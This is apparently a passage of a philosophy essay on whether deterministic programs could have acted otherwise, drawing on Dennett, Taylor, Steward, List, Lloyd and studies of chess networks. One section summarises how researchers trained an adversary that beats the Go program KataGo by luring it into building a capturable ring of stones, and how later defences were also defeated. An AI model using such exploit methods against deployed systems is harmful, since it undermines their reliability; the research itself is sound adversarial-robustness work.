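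A comment by Scott Aaronson bears more directly on move B. He pointed out that our algorithms might never list many of the things we could do, and suggested talking about a space of internal states instead. This would let us count possibilities that a search skips, such as B's second reply. But possibility would then no longer be a label the algorithm has attached, and Yudkowsky would need another explanation of why we think of these cases as open.

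A later post, *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"*, suggests that "could" reflects the impossibility of knowing what an algorithm will choose. No general method can predict the output of every algorithm, but if a chess program stops at a fixed depth, someone can learn its move in advance by running the same code on a faster computer. The slower program searches the same moves and replies whether or not anyone already knows the result.

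### The program that didn't castle

Taylor and Dennett look beyond the single decision by imagining two deterministic chess programs that play each other repeatedly on one computer. The games differ because the programs sometimes use pseudo-random numbers, but a restart would repeat the same series. Suppose one program, P, loses a game in which it didn't castle. Castling moves the king to a safer square, and the rules allowed it. Could P have castled?

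If we returned the computer to exactly the state it was in and ran it again, P would not castle, however many times we did this. We could instead look at other games in which P faced a similar position. Taylor and Dennett think this second method answers the question people are really asking. The blog post *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* (2010) summarizes their argument and explains that each game counts as one of the possible worlds in the set X and is evidence of what the program can do.

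Suppose that P reached a similar position 40 times and castled 30 times. Another version of P has a bug that leaves castling off its list of moves, so it never castled in its 40 games. On the narrow reading, neither version could have castled in the game it lost. On the broad reading, P could have, but the buggy version could not. A programmer needs to know this difference because giving king safety more weight might improve P, but it would not help the buggy version until she repaired its list of moves.

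Taylor and Dennett treat causes in a similar way. The computer's starting state was sufficient for P's defeat, since it fixed every move of the game. But P may also lose from many other starting states, so this one does little to explain the loss. To find out whether failing to castle caused the defeat, we can check whether P castled in any of the similar games that it lost. If it never did, failing to castle was necessary for defeat, at least within that set of games. Taylor and Dennett require this set to include cases with and without the supposed cause, and with and without the effect, because otherwise there is nothing to compare. A set containing only exact repetitions of the lost game would fail this requirement.

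They also deny that genuine randomness would add worthwhile possibilities or abilities. If P took its random numbers from a Geiger counter, it would presumably still castle in about three-quarters of such positions. Information Philosopher objects that genuine randomness and pseudo-randomness differ in practice, since someone with a fast enough computer could work out the rule behind pseudo-random numbers. An opponent who did this might be able to predict P's moves, so genuine randomness could sometimes help P win, but it would not make P better at castling.

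With a Geiger counter, P could have castled even on the narrow reading. The blog post questions whether this kind of possibility is worth having. If a person could have done either of two things with everything about her the same up to the moment of choice, nothing in her character can explain why she did one and not the other. Similarly, P's scores would be the same whether it castled or not, and only the Geiger counter would make the difference.

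### Has the subject changed?

An incompatibilist can accept all of this and still say that Taylor and Dennett have answered a different question. One reader of the blog post compared their argument to saying that the golfer could have made the shot if the grass had been at a different angle. Another objected that the other worlds are imaginary and that nobody can choose to go to them. The second objection doesn't fit the chess example, because all 40 games took place. But they took place on other occasions, and the incompatibilist is asking whether the program could have played a different move on this one.

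The blog's author replied that Taylor and Dennett are concerned with the moral and practical consequences of determinism, not its metaphysics. If so, they deny that the incompatibilist's claim about the exact situation matters, not that it is true. They therefore need to show that the broad reading gives people everything they have reason to care about.

Fischer suggests that scientists use broad notions of possibility because they have practical aims and don't know every detail of the past. It is hard to tell how much each reason contributes when scientists study people, but a chess program lets us separate them. An engineer may have a complete record of P's state, including the next pseudo-random number, but like the delivery robot's engineers, she still has to look at similar situations to decide what to repair. I think this favours Taylor and Dennett, because the broad reading is useful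 even to someone who knows the whole relevant past.

The same example also counts against Dennett's argument that nobody could investigate what would happen in exactly the same state. That may be true of people and their brains, but engineers often save a program's state and rerun the program from it to reproduce a fault. So for programs, anyone can check the answer to the narrow question, though it is always the same.

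Fischer pictures freedom as several paths branching off from one fixed past, and he finds it unintuitive to suppose that each path open to a person has a different past behind it. The program's search tree resembles this picture because all its branches start from the position actually on the board. But the tree holds only that position fixed. If it also held the program's complete state fixed, only the branch that begins with C would be left. Someone who uses the tree to show that the program had several open paths therefore has to explain why the program's own state isn't part of the fixed past.

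### Abilities in the actual world

Dennett also uses the broad reading to argue that determinism doesn't make everything inevitable. In the Game of Life, some patterns survive by destroying others that would have damaged them. Things can therefore avoid harm in a deterministic world, and Dennett says whatever they avoid was not inevitable.

Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, replies that only things that happen can be inevitable. Suppose a chess program moves its king to escape checkmate. Nobody would call the checkmate inevitable, because it didn't happen. An incompatibilist thinks the king move was inevitable. To deny this, Dennett has to say that the checkmate could have happened, and in a deterministic program this is true only on the broad reading. But if "could have" has two readings, so does "inevitable", and the king move was inevitable in the narrow sense, though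 not in the broad one. Dennett points out that "inevitable" comes from a word meaning "unavoidable", and asks who was unable to avoid the event. Steward answers that "impossible" comes from a verb meaning "to be able", yet people use it for many things that have nothing to do with anyone's abilities.

Steward also doubts that people think about possible worlds when they say "could have". A driver who regrets turning right at a junction may say that she could have turned left because she remembers that no sign forbade it and nobody was holding a gun to her head. She is thinking about the actual junction. Looking at what happens in similar worlds tells us what would or might have happened. To learn what could have happened, we would have to ask what could have happened in each of those worlds, which would require further worlds. Steward avoids this regress by taking "Austin could have holed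 the putt" to mean that he had, at the time, an ability that made it likely that he would.

On this view, whether P could have castled depends on its code and the position on the board. The 30 games in which it castled are evidence that it has the ability, but they aren't what the ability consists of. The two views can give different answers about bad moves. A strong program might not give away its queen for nothing in any of 10,000 similar games, although it has everything it needs to make that move. Taylor and Dennett could widen X to include programs with different scoring formulas, but they would have to say which of these programs are still relevant to what the original could have done.

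Steward's account is also hard to apply to a program because people show their abilities when they try to do something, and it isn't clear what would count as a chess program trying to castle. If trying means that castling becomes the selected move and the rest of the machine carries it out, the account is close to McCarthy and Hayes's definition, which even the doll satisfies. If it means that castling gets the highest score, we again have to decide which scores could have been different.

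Steward thinks it is an illusion that Austin could not have holed the putt "given conditions as they precisely were". In her view, either these words add nothing, and he could have holed it, or they turn the question into one about what would have happened if everything had been exactly as it was. She considers this question senseless because it supposes nothing contrary to fact. Her view is harder to accept for a program that engineers can return to an earlier state and run again. Steward could reply that the second run is a new event, which shows that the program is deterministic but not what it was able to do the first time.

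Her conclusion is almost the reverse of Dennett's. She thinks that everyday claims about what could have happened are simply true, and that determinism is therefore hard to believe, since it allows only one possible future. She also holds that the Game of Life may contain no alternative possibilities. If so, it seems that a chess program running on its grid could not have castled when it didn't, even if it castled in other games.

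But people say "it could have castled" about programs on ordinary computers, and they don't usually take it back when they learn that the computer is deterministic. Steward might say they mean only that castling was legal. That is unlikely, because castling was also legal for the version of P with the bug, yet a programmer who had found the bug would say it could not have castled.

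## Does explaining a system as an agent commit us to its having alternatives?

Steward also argues that agency requires some form of indeterminism, meaning that more than one future is possible. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List reaches a similar conclusion, but he thinks a deterministic brain or machine can meet the requirement. In his view, anyone who explains a system's behavior by treating it as an agent already assumes that it had alternatives. If he is right, a person who is entitled to claim 2 is usually entitled to claim 3 as well, and is close to being entitled to claim 4.

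List holds that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- It is an intentional agent, with goals, beliefs and desires.
- It has alternative possibilities, which are different courses of action it could take.
- It has causal control, which means that its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

He applies the same conditions to people, animals and machines, and he doesn't mention consciousness in any of the conditions. An adult who signs a contract in normal circumstances presumably meets all three, but a sleepwalker who hurts someone doesn't.

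### Options inside an explanation

The argument for alternatives starts from how social scientists explain behaviour. List says that to explain why a man voted for a small party, a political scientist assumes that the man could choose among several parties, considered them in light of his preferences, and picked one on that basis. The second and third assumptions make no sense without the first. Questions about machines often have the same form. People who ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction want to know why it drove on rather than stopping.

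Options can matter to an explanation even if nobody takes them. *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List 2011) points out that adding or removing such an option can change what a theory predicts. For example, an employee with an offer from another firm may get a pay rise and stay, and to explain the rise we have to say that she could have left.

List claims only that agents sometimes have alternatives when they act, so a chess player with a single legal reply to a check is not a counterexample.

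An explanation can also rely on a false assumption, so List needs a reason to think that agents really do have alternatives. He appeals to the "naturalistic ontological attitude", which he takes from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Arthur Fine and which holds that our best guide to what exists in any domain is our best scientific theory of it. For example, economists need the concept of unemployment, so we accept that unemployment is real even though quantum mechanics doesn't mention it. List argues that if our best explanations of behaviour require alternatives, and alternatives don't conflict with the rest of science, we have good reason to believe in them, at least provisionally.

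A sceptic may answer that alternatives are a useful fiction, like the assumption that water is a continuous fluid, which physicists use to explain waves although water consists of molecules. List could reply that this assumption fails his second test because it conflicts with what chemists know about water. His case therefore depends on showing that alternatives don't conflict with determinism in the same way.

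The philosopher Gideon Rosen raised a different doubt. These explanations may need only options that agents imagine, not real ones. McCarthy's robot, for instance, only had to represent two ways of painting the ceiling and the stepladder. List replies that economists distinguish the options a person has from her "consideration set", the ones she pays attention to. Economists can say that the cheapest jam was available to a shopper who overlooked it.

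This shows that the options aren't just imagined, but it doesn't show what kind of real possibility economists need. Economists may mean only that the shopper would have got the cheap jam if she had reached for it, which is a conditional like Moore's. List considers such conditionals too weak for free will. But explaining jam sales doesn't seem to require anything stronger, so it gives us no reason to believe in anything stronger.

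### One description, two futures

List reconciles alternatives with determinism by separating two levels of description. A physical state includes every particle, while an agential state includes only what a theory of agency would cover, such as a person's beliefs, goals and circumstances. Two people can't differ in their agential states without some physical difference, but many physical states can realise the same agential state.

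Suppose that a woman in a café is a deterministic system. She is thirsty, likes both tea and coffee, and knows that the café sells both. This agential description fits two physical states, *a* and *b*, which differ only in the activity of a few neurons. The laws of nature take her from *a* to ordering tea and from *b* to ordering coffee. Each physical state has exactly one successor, so she has no alternatives at the physical level. But the agential description is the same in both states, so it is compatible with her ordering either drink. If she is in state *a* and orders tea, ordering coffee was still agentially possible.

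To put this generally, let a history *h* give the system's physical state *h*(*t*) at each time *t*, and let σ be the function that takes each physical state to its agential state. Then an action A is agentially possible in *h* at time *t* if and only if there is a physically possible history *h*′ in which the system does A after *t* and

σ(*h*′(*s*)) = σ(*h*(*s*)) for every time *s* up to and including *t*.

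The definition keeps the whole agential past fixed. If the woman could have reached state *b* only by burning her tongue on tea that morning, *b* would belong to a different agential past, so it would not make coffee possible for her now.

In Taylor and Dennett's terms, List's set X contains every world that shares the actual agential past. List notes that one might find their allowance for small differences ad hoc, and his definition replaces it with a rule. His definition also comes closer to Fischer's picture of several paths branching off from one past, provided we describe that past in agential terms.

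List finds support for this in the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of "can", on which the word always means "can, in view of" something the context supplies. A traveller can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but may not be able to in view of her bank balance. When a judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, List thinks the judge means in view of the murderer's capacities as an agent, not in view of the complete physical history of the world. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, thinks people underrate this kind of defence of compatibilism but calls List's agent-level form questionable.

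The most common objection is that the openness is only ignorance. Someone who knew the woman was in state *a* would know she was going to order tea. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, makes a similar point with a probabilistic model that contains both levels. Once the model includes physical determinism, doing otherwise becomes impossible at the agential level too. List answers that agential possibility is defined without reference to physical states, so facts about them can't refute it. He also denies that the lowest level has any special authority. He and Marcus Pivato describe an imaginary world with no lowest level, which is deterministic at even-numbered levels and indeterministic at odd-numbered ones.

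### What the toy case leaves unsettled

List's formal result is that physical determinism is compatible with agential alternatives if the physical and agential levels are related in a suitable way. It doesn't show that they are related in this way in any actual person or machine. List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants because he prefers them, but he says he could order something else. By his definition, this requires a physically possible history in which he has the same tastes, beliefs and agential past but orders wine. There may well be one. He points out that people sometimes act against their preferences, so preferences don't settle what they will do.

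A program that always plays its highest-scored move never acts against its preferences. In the small search described earlier, C scored 4 and A scored 3. If the agential description includes the program's rating C above A, then the program plays C in every history that fits the description, and A was not agentially possible. If the description includes only the program's current position and its desire to win, it also fits histories in which slightly different scores lead to A. So whether A was agentially possible depends on whether we count the scores as beliefs.

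List sometimes describes agential possibility differently, as the availability of the options that our theories of agency ascribe to an agent. A decision theorist draws a tree with a branch for every option and marks one as rational, and List says that the others are still possible. On this account, A was possible whatever the scores were. This account can give a different answer from the first, because the tree may include a branch on which the program gives away its queen for nothing even if no physically possible history with the same agential past contains that move. The toy case shows only that determinism is compatible with the kind of possibility that requires such a history.

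The philosopher John Maier's view avoids this disagreement. According to List, Maier introduces "agentive modalities", a kind of possibility that is based on an agent's options and not defined in terms of any other kind. An option then doesn't require an alternative history. But Maier takes no explicit view on how options relate to physical possibility, so his account leaves open whether a deterministic system can have more than one. In later work that List calls the closest precursor to his own, Maier argues that AI systems can have free will because decision-theoretic models apply to them.

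### Coins, weather and luck

Almost any coarse description leaves something open. "The coin is in the air" fits both heads and tails, and a forecaster's summary of the atmosphere may fit both a storm and a calm evening. This clearly doesn't give coins or clouds free will. List accepts that his model also shows how chance can arise in a deterministic world. He excludes coins and clouds because they aren't agents, and he distinguishes randomness from having options. Theories of agency represent people as choosing, not as producing random results.

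This answers the objection, but it also shows that branching contributes little to making something a choice. The same diagram could describe the woman in the café or a coin toss. Her order is a choice because she is an agent and what she orders depends on what she wants.

Branching can also provide possibilities that aren't abilities. An agential description of a hopeless golfer is consistent with some histories in which he holes a long putt by accident. List mentions David Storrs-Fox's suggestion to also require that the person would succeed if he tried. That would exclude the hopeless golfer, but it would also exclude Austin, because he tried and missed.

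The philosopher Alfred Mele has raised a related worry about luck. If the woman could have ordered coffee with exactly the same thoughts and desires, nothing in her mind seems to explain why she ordered tea. List replies that a person can endorse one option even when others are possible. He thinks Luther could have taken back his criticism of the Church, but only by betraying his convictions. This reply works well for Luther, who had strong reasons on one side. It is less helpful when someone likes tea and coffee equally, though few people would mind if luck decided that choice.

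### What the action depends on

List's third condition says that the agent's intentional states must cause what it does. He counts a mental state as the difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If the person did not have that state, she would not perform the action.
2. If she had that state in other similar circumstances, she would also perform the action.

In List's example, a committee member raises his arm because he intends to vote yes. Without the intention, his arm would have stayed down, and with the same intention in a slightly different meeting, it would still have gone up. The exact state of his neurons doesn't meet the first condition, because without it a slightly different state would probably have realised the same intention, and his arm would have gone up anyway.

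Engineers can run the same tests on a machine. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to delete a folder, apparently because it represents the folder as the only copy. The engineers can change that representation and see whether the assistant deletes the folder. They can also reword the request without changing the representation and see whether the assistant still refuses. Like the experiments with the mice, these tests can show that the assistant refused because of what it represented, but not that it could have deleted the folder while representing the same things.

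### Alternatives without blame

Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, named after List's term for his own view, accepts that a system can be deterministic at one level and open at another. But he objects to the argument from explanation because, he says, theories of choice try to explain behaviour, not justify blame. An anthropologist may explain an ancient ritual by what people believed about their gods without showing that the ritual was justified. Similarly, the alternatives that economists need may not be enough to make anyone responsible. In correspondence with Wright, List replied that responsibility belongs to the agential level, so we should judge claims about it there. Wright agrees about the level but thinks our ordinary idea of responsibility may still include a condition that determinism rules out.

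*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* makes a related criticism, that List confuses free will with functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without constant human intervention. Strong free will, on its account, also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of values, which requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. Moral responsibility requires sensitivity to norms as well. The paper holds that current AI systems have functional autonomy at most, and warns that List's view would let developers say, "The system decided, not us."

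Part of this criticism doesn't apply to List's view. List says that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because responsibility also requires moral thinking. Great apes may have free will without moral responsibility. A developer therefore can't shift the blame to a system just by showing that it meets List's three conditions for free will. The paper also says that List gives high-level states no causal power, but his third condition requires them to have it.

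The point about goals is harder for List to answer. Following the libertarian philosopher Robert Kane, the paper argues that a goal a developer wrote into a system is not the system's own. List rejects the demand that agents control everything that shaped their preferences, because no human being could meet it. But the ability to revise one's goals is a much weaker requirement, which many people meet when they change some of their deepest aims, and List's conditions don't include it.

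### Why not the chess computer?

List thinks we shouldn't ascribe free will to a chess computer or a thermostat, because explanations of them without agency are feasible and, by some standards, simpler. The chess computer looks at every legal move and plays the one that its objective function scores highest. This description contains options, an evaluation and a choice, so the computer seems to have a simple form of free will, a conclusion List finds counterintuitive. But we can equally describe the computer, without mentioning choice, as a deterministic system with a rule that takes each position to exactly one next position. Likewise, we can say that a thermostat chooses to heat the room, or we can describe it as a mechanism. List allows that we might ascribe free will to an AI system so complex that explanations without agency are no longer practical.

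This seems right for the thermostat, but the chess computer is less clear. Every deterministic program has a rule that takes each of its states to the next one. If having such a rule were enough to rule out alternatives, no deterministic program could have them, however complex. List must therefore mean that people can actually use the rule to explain what the program does. But Dennett already thought this impractical for the best chess computers of 1971. List also concedes in a note that if we have to mention the objective function to state the rule, we may not have eliminated choice from the explanation.

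One of List's own examples, which resembles Dennett's stockbroker, makes the exclusion harder to defend. He imagines two taxi drivers who take him to different stations on different days. It is hard to see what the journeys have in common if we describe them physically, but it is obvious once we treat the drivers as agents. Similarly, two chess programs with unrelated code may both capture an undefended queen. We can predict each program's move from its own rule, but only an intentional explanation accounts for why they play alike.

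### When someone computes the internals

Suppose that on Monday nobody can explain what an AI system does except by treating it as an agent. On Tuesday an engineer finishes a tool that explains its behaviour just as well from its code. By List's rule, we should now stop saying that the system has alternatives. But the system has not changed, and it would be very strange if it lost an ability because an engineer wrote a tool.

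List can avoid this result because he treats explanatory success only as an indicator. On his view, the engineer has removed some evidence without changing whether the system has alternatives. But then a simple explanation of a chess computer removes only one reason for thinking that it has alternatives, and doesn't show that it lacks them. List also holds that people might still be able to do otherwise even if scientists reduced psychology to physics, as long as we went on using psychological descriptions. He says that higher-level phenomena don't disappear when we learn how they emerge. If that is true of people, he needs to explain why it isn't true of chess computers.

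Wright makes a similar point about knowing the internals, although he is arguing against List's account of people, not his treatment of chess computers. He imagines a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a slit. If an atom passes through, a red light comes on, and if it hits the surrounding surface, a green light comes on. A description that leaves out the atom's exact path fits both results. Now suppose a detector measures each atom's velocity after release and shows that this atom will pass through. Wright thinks we can no longer say that the green light could come on, and that with hindsight we should say the same about any earlier atom.

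Wright applies this to a man who stays in London for the weekend instead of visiting a friend in Manchester. If determinism is true, the man's atoms could not have been in Manchester, and if his atoms could not have been there, then neither could his body, and so neither could he. List accuses van Inwagen of mixing levels in the consequence argument, because the laws and the remote past belong to physics, while the judge's abilities belong to the theory of agency. Wright replies that his own argument connects the levels only with "if … then", which List permits. List can still deny that what is physically impossible for the atoms is agentially impossible for the man, and Wright relies on the slit to make this denial look unreasonable.

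List's definition can accommodate the detector. An agential state includes the agent's large-scale surroundings, so the equivalent state of Wright's machine would include the detector's display. Once the detector has given its reading, every history with the same coarse past leads to the red light. List can therefore agree that the green light is no longer possible and still say that it was possible when the atom left the machine.

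But the same reasoning has the odd consequence that a chess program can lose its alternatives because of a printout it never receives. Suppose that a faster computer in the next room prints the program's move before the program has finished its search. Every history that contains this printout leads to the same move, so the program has no alternatives left, although it might have had several without the printout. List could answer that a theory of agency would leave the printout out of the agential state, because it has no effect on the program. In that case, the agential state can't include everything in the surroundings that is large enough to see, and we have to decide which facts matter to the agent before we can say what it could have done.

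## What does a prediction made without the internals leave out?

Chess players used to adjourn unfinished tournament games overnight. The player whose turn it was wrote down her next move and sealed it in an envelope. If her opponent told a friend that evening that she might have sealed a rook check, he meant only that he didn't know what was on the paper. Suppose the arbiter opened the envelope the next morning and found a pawn move. If the opponent then said again that she might have sealed the rook check, he meant that she had been able to seal it, since he now knew that she hadn't.

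People use "might" both for what they can't rule out and for what a program is able to do, and it is easy to confuse the two. Someone who can't predict a program's next move says that it might play any of several moves, and after it moves, she says that it might have played one of the others. Her ignorance was enough to make the first remark true, but whether the second is true depends on the program. If she had overlooked that only one move was legal, several moves were possible for all she knew, but the program could play only one. And if she had known the move in advance, she could still have asked whether the program was able to play another.

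### Predicting the result without the moves

The intentional stance can be useful even when we can't use it to predict what a system will do next. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says he can't predict the moves of the former world champion Garry Kasparov. If Kasparov played a slightly weaker grandmaster, Yudkowsky would guess the same move for either player in any given position, because he can only choose the best move he can see himself. He can still test his belief that Kasparov is the better player, because it implies that Kasparov will probably win.

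He gives a more familiar example, in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't say which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He only has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. He doesn't need to know where the drive begins. By contrast, he would have to start from the planets' present positions and work forward step by step to predict precisely where they will be.

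If a passenger is right that the friend driving him to the airport knows the city, he can also say that the friend would have turned right if roadworks had blocked the left turn. This is a claim about ability in the broad sense, and it rests on what he knows about the friend, not on his uncertainty about which way the friend will turn at each junction. He would be just as uncertain with a driver who knew only one route, and on a day without roadworks that driver would also get him to his flight.

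He also imagines a computer opponent built from his own predictions. For every position, he writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move, and the computer picks its moves at random with those probabilities. At every turn, he is as uncertain about the computer's next move as about Kasparov's, but the computer is far less skilled. He would easily beat it, and Kasparov would easily beat him. Suppose he gives a 2 per cent chance to a move that seems to throw away a queen. If Kasparov plays it, he has probably seen something that the predictor missed, whereas the computer would be playing it by chance and would probably just lose its queen.

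The 2 per cent describes the predictor's ignorance in both cases, but it is also how often the computer makes such moves. If a Geiger counter supplies its random numbers, the computer could have played another move even on the narrow reading, whereas a deterministic program as strong as Kasparov could not, although it is the better player. A predictor therefore can't work out from her probabilities alone which moves were open to a system.

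### Does a free choice have to be unpredictable?

Ignorance and freedom may still be connected, because people usually don't know what they will choose until they have chosen it. The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that this is why we feel free, and that it would be true even in a deterministic world. He uses the term "decider" for anything that takes in information, processes it and issues a decision, so even a thermostat counts.

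His argument adapts Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose that every decider has to answer yes or no within a time limit, and that silence counts as no. Number the deciders and the problems, and let *f*(*d*, *k*) be the answer that decider *d* gives to problem *k*. Now suppose that a program could work out *f*(*d*, *k*) for every decider and every problem within the same time limit. We could then use it to build a contrary decider, *g*, which looks up what decider *k* says about problem *k* and says the opposite:

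*g*(*k*) = not *f*(*k*, *k*).

Because *g* also meets the time limit, it has its own number on the list. If we give *g* the problem with that number, its answer is *f*(*g*, *g*) by the definition of *f*, but we built *g* to give the opposite answer. This is a contradiction, so no such program exists. A slower program can still predict every decision, as *Free agency and determinism* (2021) notes in its account of the argument. But any general method of predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the deciders do. Lloyd concludes that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself.

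He turns this into a test that deciders give themselves. It has four questions:

- Am I a decider?
- Do I decide by a process that a computer could simulate in principle?
- Can I model my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least in part?
- Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A decider that can truthfully answer yes to the first three questions and no to the last will probably believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails the test because it is too simple to model itself. A phone's operating system does better because it has to allocate memory to its own work as well as to apps. Lloyd admits that someone could wire a simple machine to answer "yes, yes, yes, no" to any four questions, but he doesn't think this matters, because the test is only about what a decider believes. He says that compatibilists can use his results to justify a central feature of free will, and incompatibilists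 to explain the illusion of it.

One of his own examples shows that other people may be able to predict a choice that the person making it can't. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He studied the menu for a long time and felt that anything was possible, but he always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife knew all along that he would.

List thinks such predictions don't threaten freedom. His friends know his taste in drinks and can predict his order, but he sees no conflict between choosing freely and choosing for reasons other people understand. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson partly disagrees. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he grants that free will isn't the same as unpredictability, but he tends to think free will requires "Knightian" unpredictability, where nobody can even put reliable probabilities on what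 will happen. He compares this to the view that intelligent behaviour is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient.

The disagreement matters for software. An engineer can copy a deterministic program with its complete state and run the copy first, so such a program can't meet Aaronson's condition. On List's view, it might still have alternatives. I think he is right that being predictable doesn't take a choice away, but being predictable for good reasons doesn't show that there was one. A man who couldn't bring himself to order wine would be as easy to predict as one who merely disliked it. To tell them apart, their friends would have to see what each does when he has a strong reason to order it.

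### Grandmaster chess without a search

We can also predict a system's moves well without learning how it finds them. The small minimax program described earlier works out replies before it moves, but the strong chess player that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues built in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) does not. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds per move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They then trained neural networks to predict these estimates from the position and the move alone. The largest network had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To play, it estimates the chance of winning for each legal move and picks the one with the highest.

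This network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, while Stockfish, at the setting that produced the training data, solved 99.8 per cent. Memorisation can't explain the network's puzzle score, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues report that the team behind another program, Leela Chess Zero, soon described networks of similar size that played better.

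The woman from the first section could treat this network and a minimax program in the same way. She can predict that both will capture an undefended queen but will usually leave it alone if taking it would allow checkmate. But if she said that her opponent took her queen because it had checked her replies, she would be right only about the minimax program. The two also differ in which options they represent. The network scores every legal move but examines no replies, whereas a minimax program may examine many replies to one move and drop another move after examining a single reply.

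Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess network on data that gave every position with a forced mate a winning chance of 100 per cent. The network therefore rates mate in three and mate in five equally, and since it has no record of its earlier moves, it may begin one plan and then switch to another. As a result, it sometimes draws or even loses from a clearly winning position. Someone who predicts that the network will carry out a mate in three because it wants to win will be puzzled when it doesn't. Ruoss and colleagues could explain the failure because they knew how they had prepared the data. They fixed it by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network's five best moves all scored above 99 per cent.

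### Looking ahead inside a network

A network that runs no search program may still have learned to look ahead within its layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found signs of this in the chess engine Leela. Leela normally combines a network with a search, but they studied only the network. It passes a position through 15 layers and gives a probability for each legal move. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't.

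In one experiment, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and then on a slightly altered position, such as one with a piece missing. They copied the internal values for a single square from the altered run into the original run and measured the change in output. The square the player would move to on her second move, after the opponent's reply, mattered far more than most. In layer 10, copying its values reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. They also trained a simple probe to read this second move from the network's internal values, and it was right 92 per cent of the time.

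They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and following one good line isn't the same as comparing several. Cruz (2025) extended their work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He found traces of moves up to seven half-moves ahead, although the last of these were faint, and evidence that the network considers alternative lines. When he disrupted the squares that mattered to one line, the network often chose the first move of the other. Similarly, a minimax program plays its next-best move when engineers lower the score of its best one.

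A network can also find a winning move and then play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would play if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the correct move ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the end. The experiments of Jenner and colleagues gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead seemed to be working. Most of the correct moves began a line that sacrificed material, and in about two-thirds of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the values in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on stopping the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. The complete engine also found the correct moves if it had enough time to search.

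Someone who saw only the quiet move would say that the network had missed the sacrifice, whether or not any layer had preferred it. But when a layer did prefer the solution, as in the forgotten puzzles, it seems more natural to say that the network could have solved the puzzle. The adjustment alone can't establish this, because in a general set of puzzles the adjusted network also solved 34.4 per cent of those whose solution no layer had ranked first. It also failed 129 puzzles that the network used to solve, though it gained 519. Its results are therefore evidence about a slightly different player. As with Taylor and Dennett's set of similar worlds, we have to decide how much we can change before we are no longer asking about the original.

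### A superhuman program that people can beat

Even the prediction that the stronger player will win can fail. KataGo is a program that plays Go better than any human. In work first published in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program purely to beat it. This attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, yet could be beaten by human amateurs. Its best strategy was to get KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, which the attacker then surrounded and captured while KataGo did nothing to prevent it. Strong human players learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help. In 2024, some of the same researchers tested three ways of defending a Go program against such attacks, and newly trained attackers defeated all three.

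Whether KataGo could have saved its ring of stones depends on which positions we consider. It usually saves a large group that is in danger, so on the broad reading it seems that it could have saved the ring. But when the group forms a ring, it often fails. Someone who knows only that KataGo wants to win has no reason to consider rings separately, because a ring is just another group that it should want to save. She has to learn from its mistakes, or from its internals, that rings are a special case. Using the intentional stance, she can count positions as similar when the same move would be rational in them, but the network may treat a quite different set of positions alike.

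### Shredder's lost bishop

The program Shredder 9.0 blundered a bishop in a top-level tournament game in 2005 and lost. Regan's *Bug in Multiple Chess Programs* attributes the blunder to a hash collision, a kind of mix-up in the program's memory.

Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, so chess programs save scores in a table to reuse them. To look up a position, the program converts it into a 64-bit key by combining random numbers that represent each piece on its square and a few other facts, such as whose turn it is. Regan cites estimates of at least 2¹³⁶ legal positions, but there are only 2⁶⁴ possible keys, so on average at least 2⁷² positions share each key. At 16 bytes per entry, a 512-megabyte table holds about 33 million scores, and a 2-megabyte table holds about 131,000. If two positions in the same search share a key, the program may use one position's score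 for the other. This rarely changes the move it plays, because a single wrong score deep in the search seldom affects the scores of the moves it is choosing between.

Regan reproduced Shredder's blunder, but only with a small, 2-megabyte table. He found a similar problem in another program, Toga II, whose analysis of one tricky position changed when he reduced its table from 64 to 32 megabytes. He could reverse the effect by changing only the move from which the program started counting towards the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after a long stretch without captures or pawn moves.

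From the intentional stance, we can say that Shredder mistakenly believed it could afford the move. This isn't a bad description, since it was relying on a score that was wrong for the position. But it doesn't say where the mistake came from, so it supports only some of the claims that people might make about the game:

| Claim about Shredder's move | What supports it |
|---|---|
| If its opponent had left a queen undefended, it would probably have taken the queen. | The intentional stance, applied to a different position |
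| If the aim had been to lose all its pieces, it would have tried to give more of them away. | The intentional stance, applied to a different goal |
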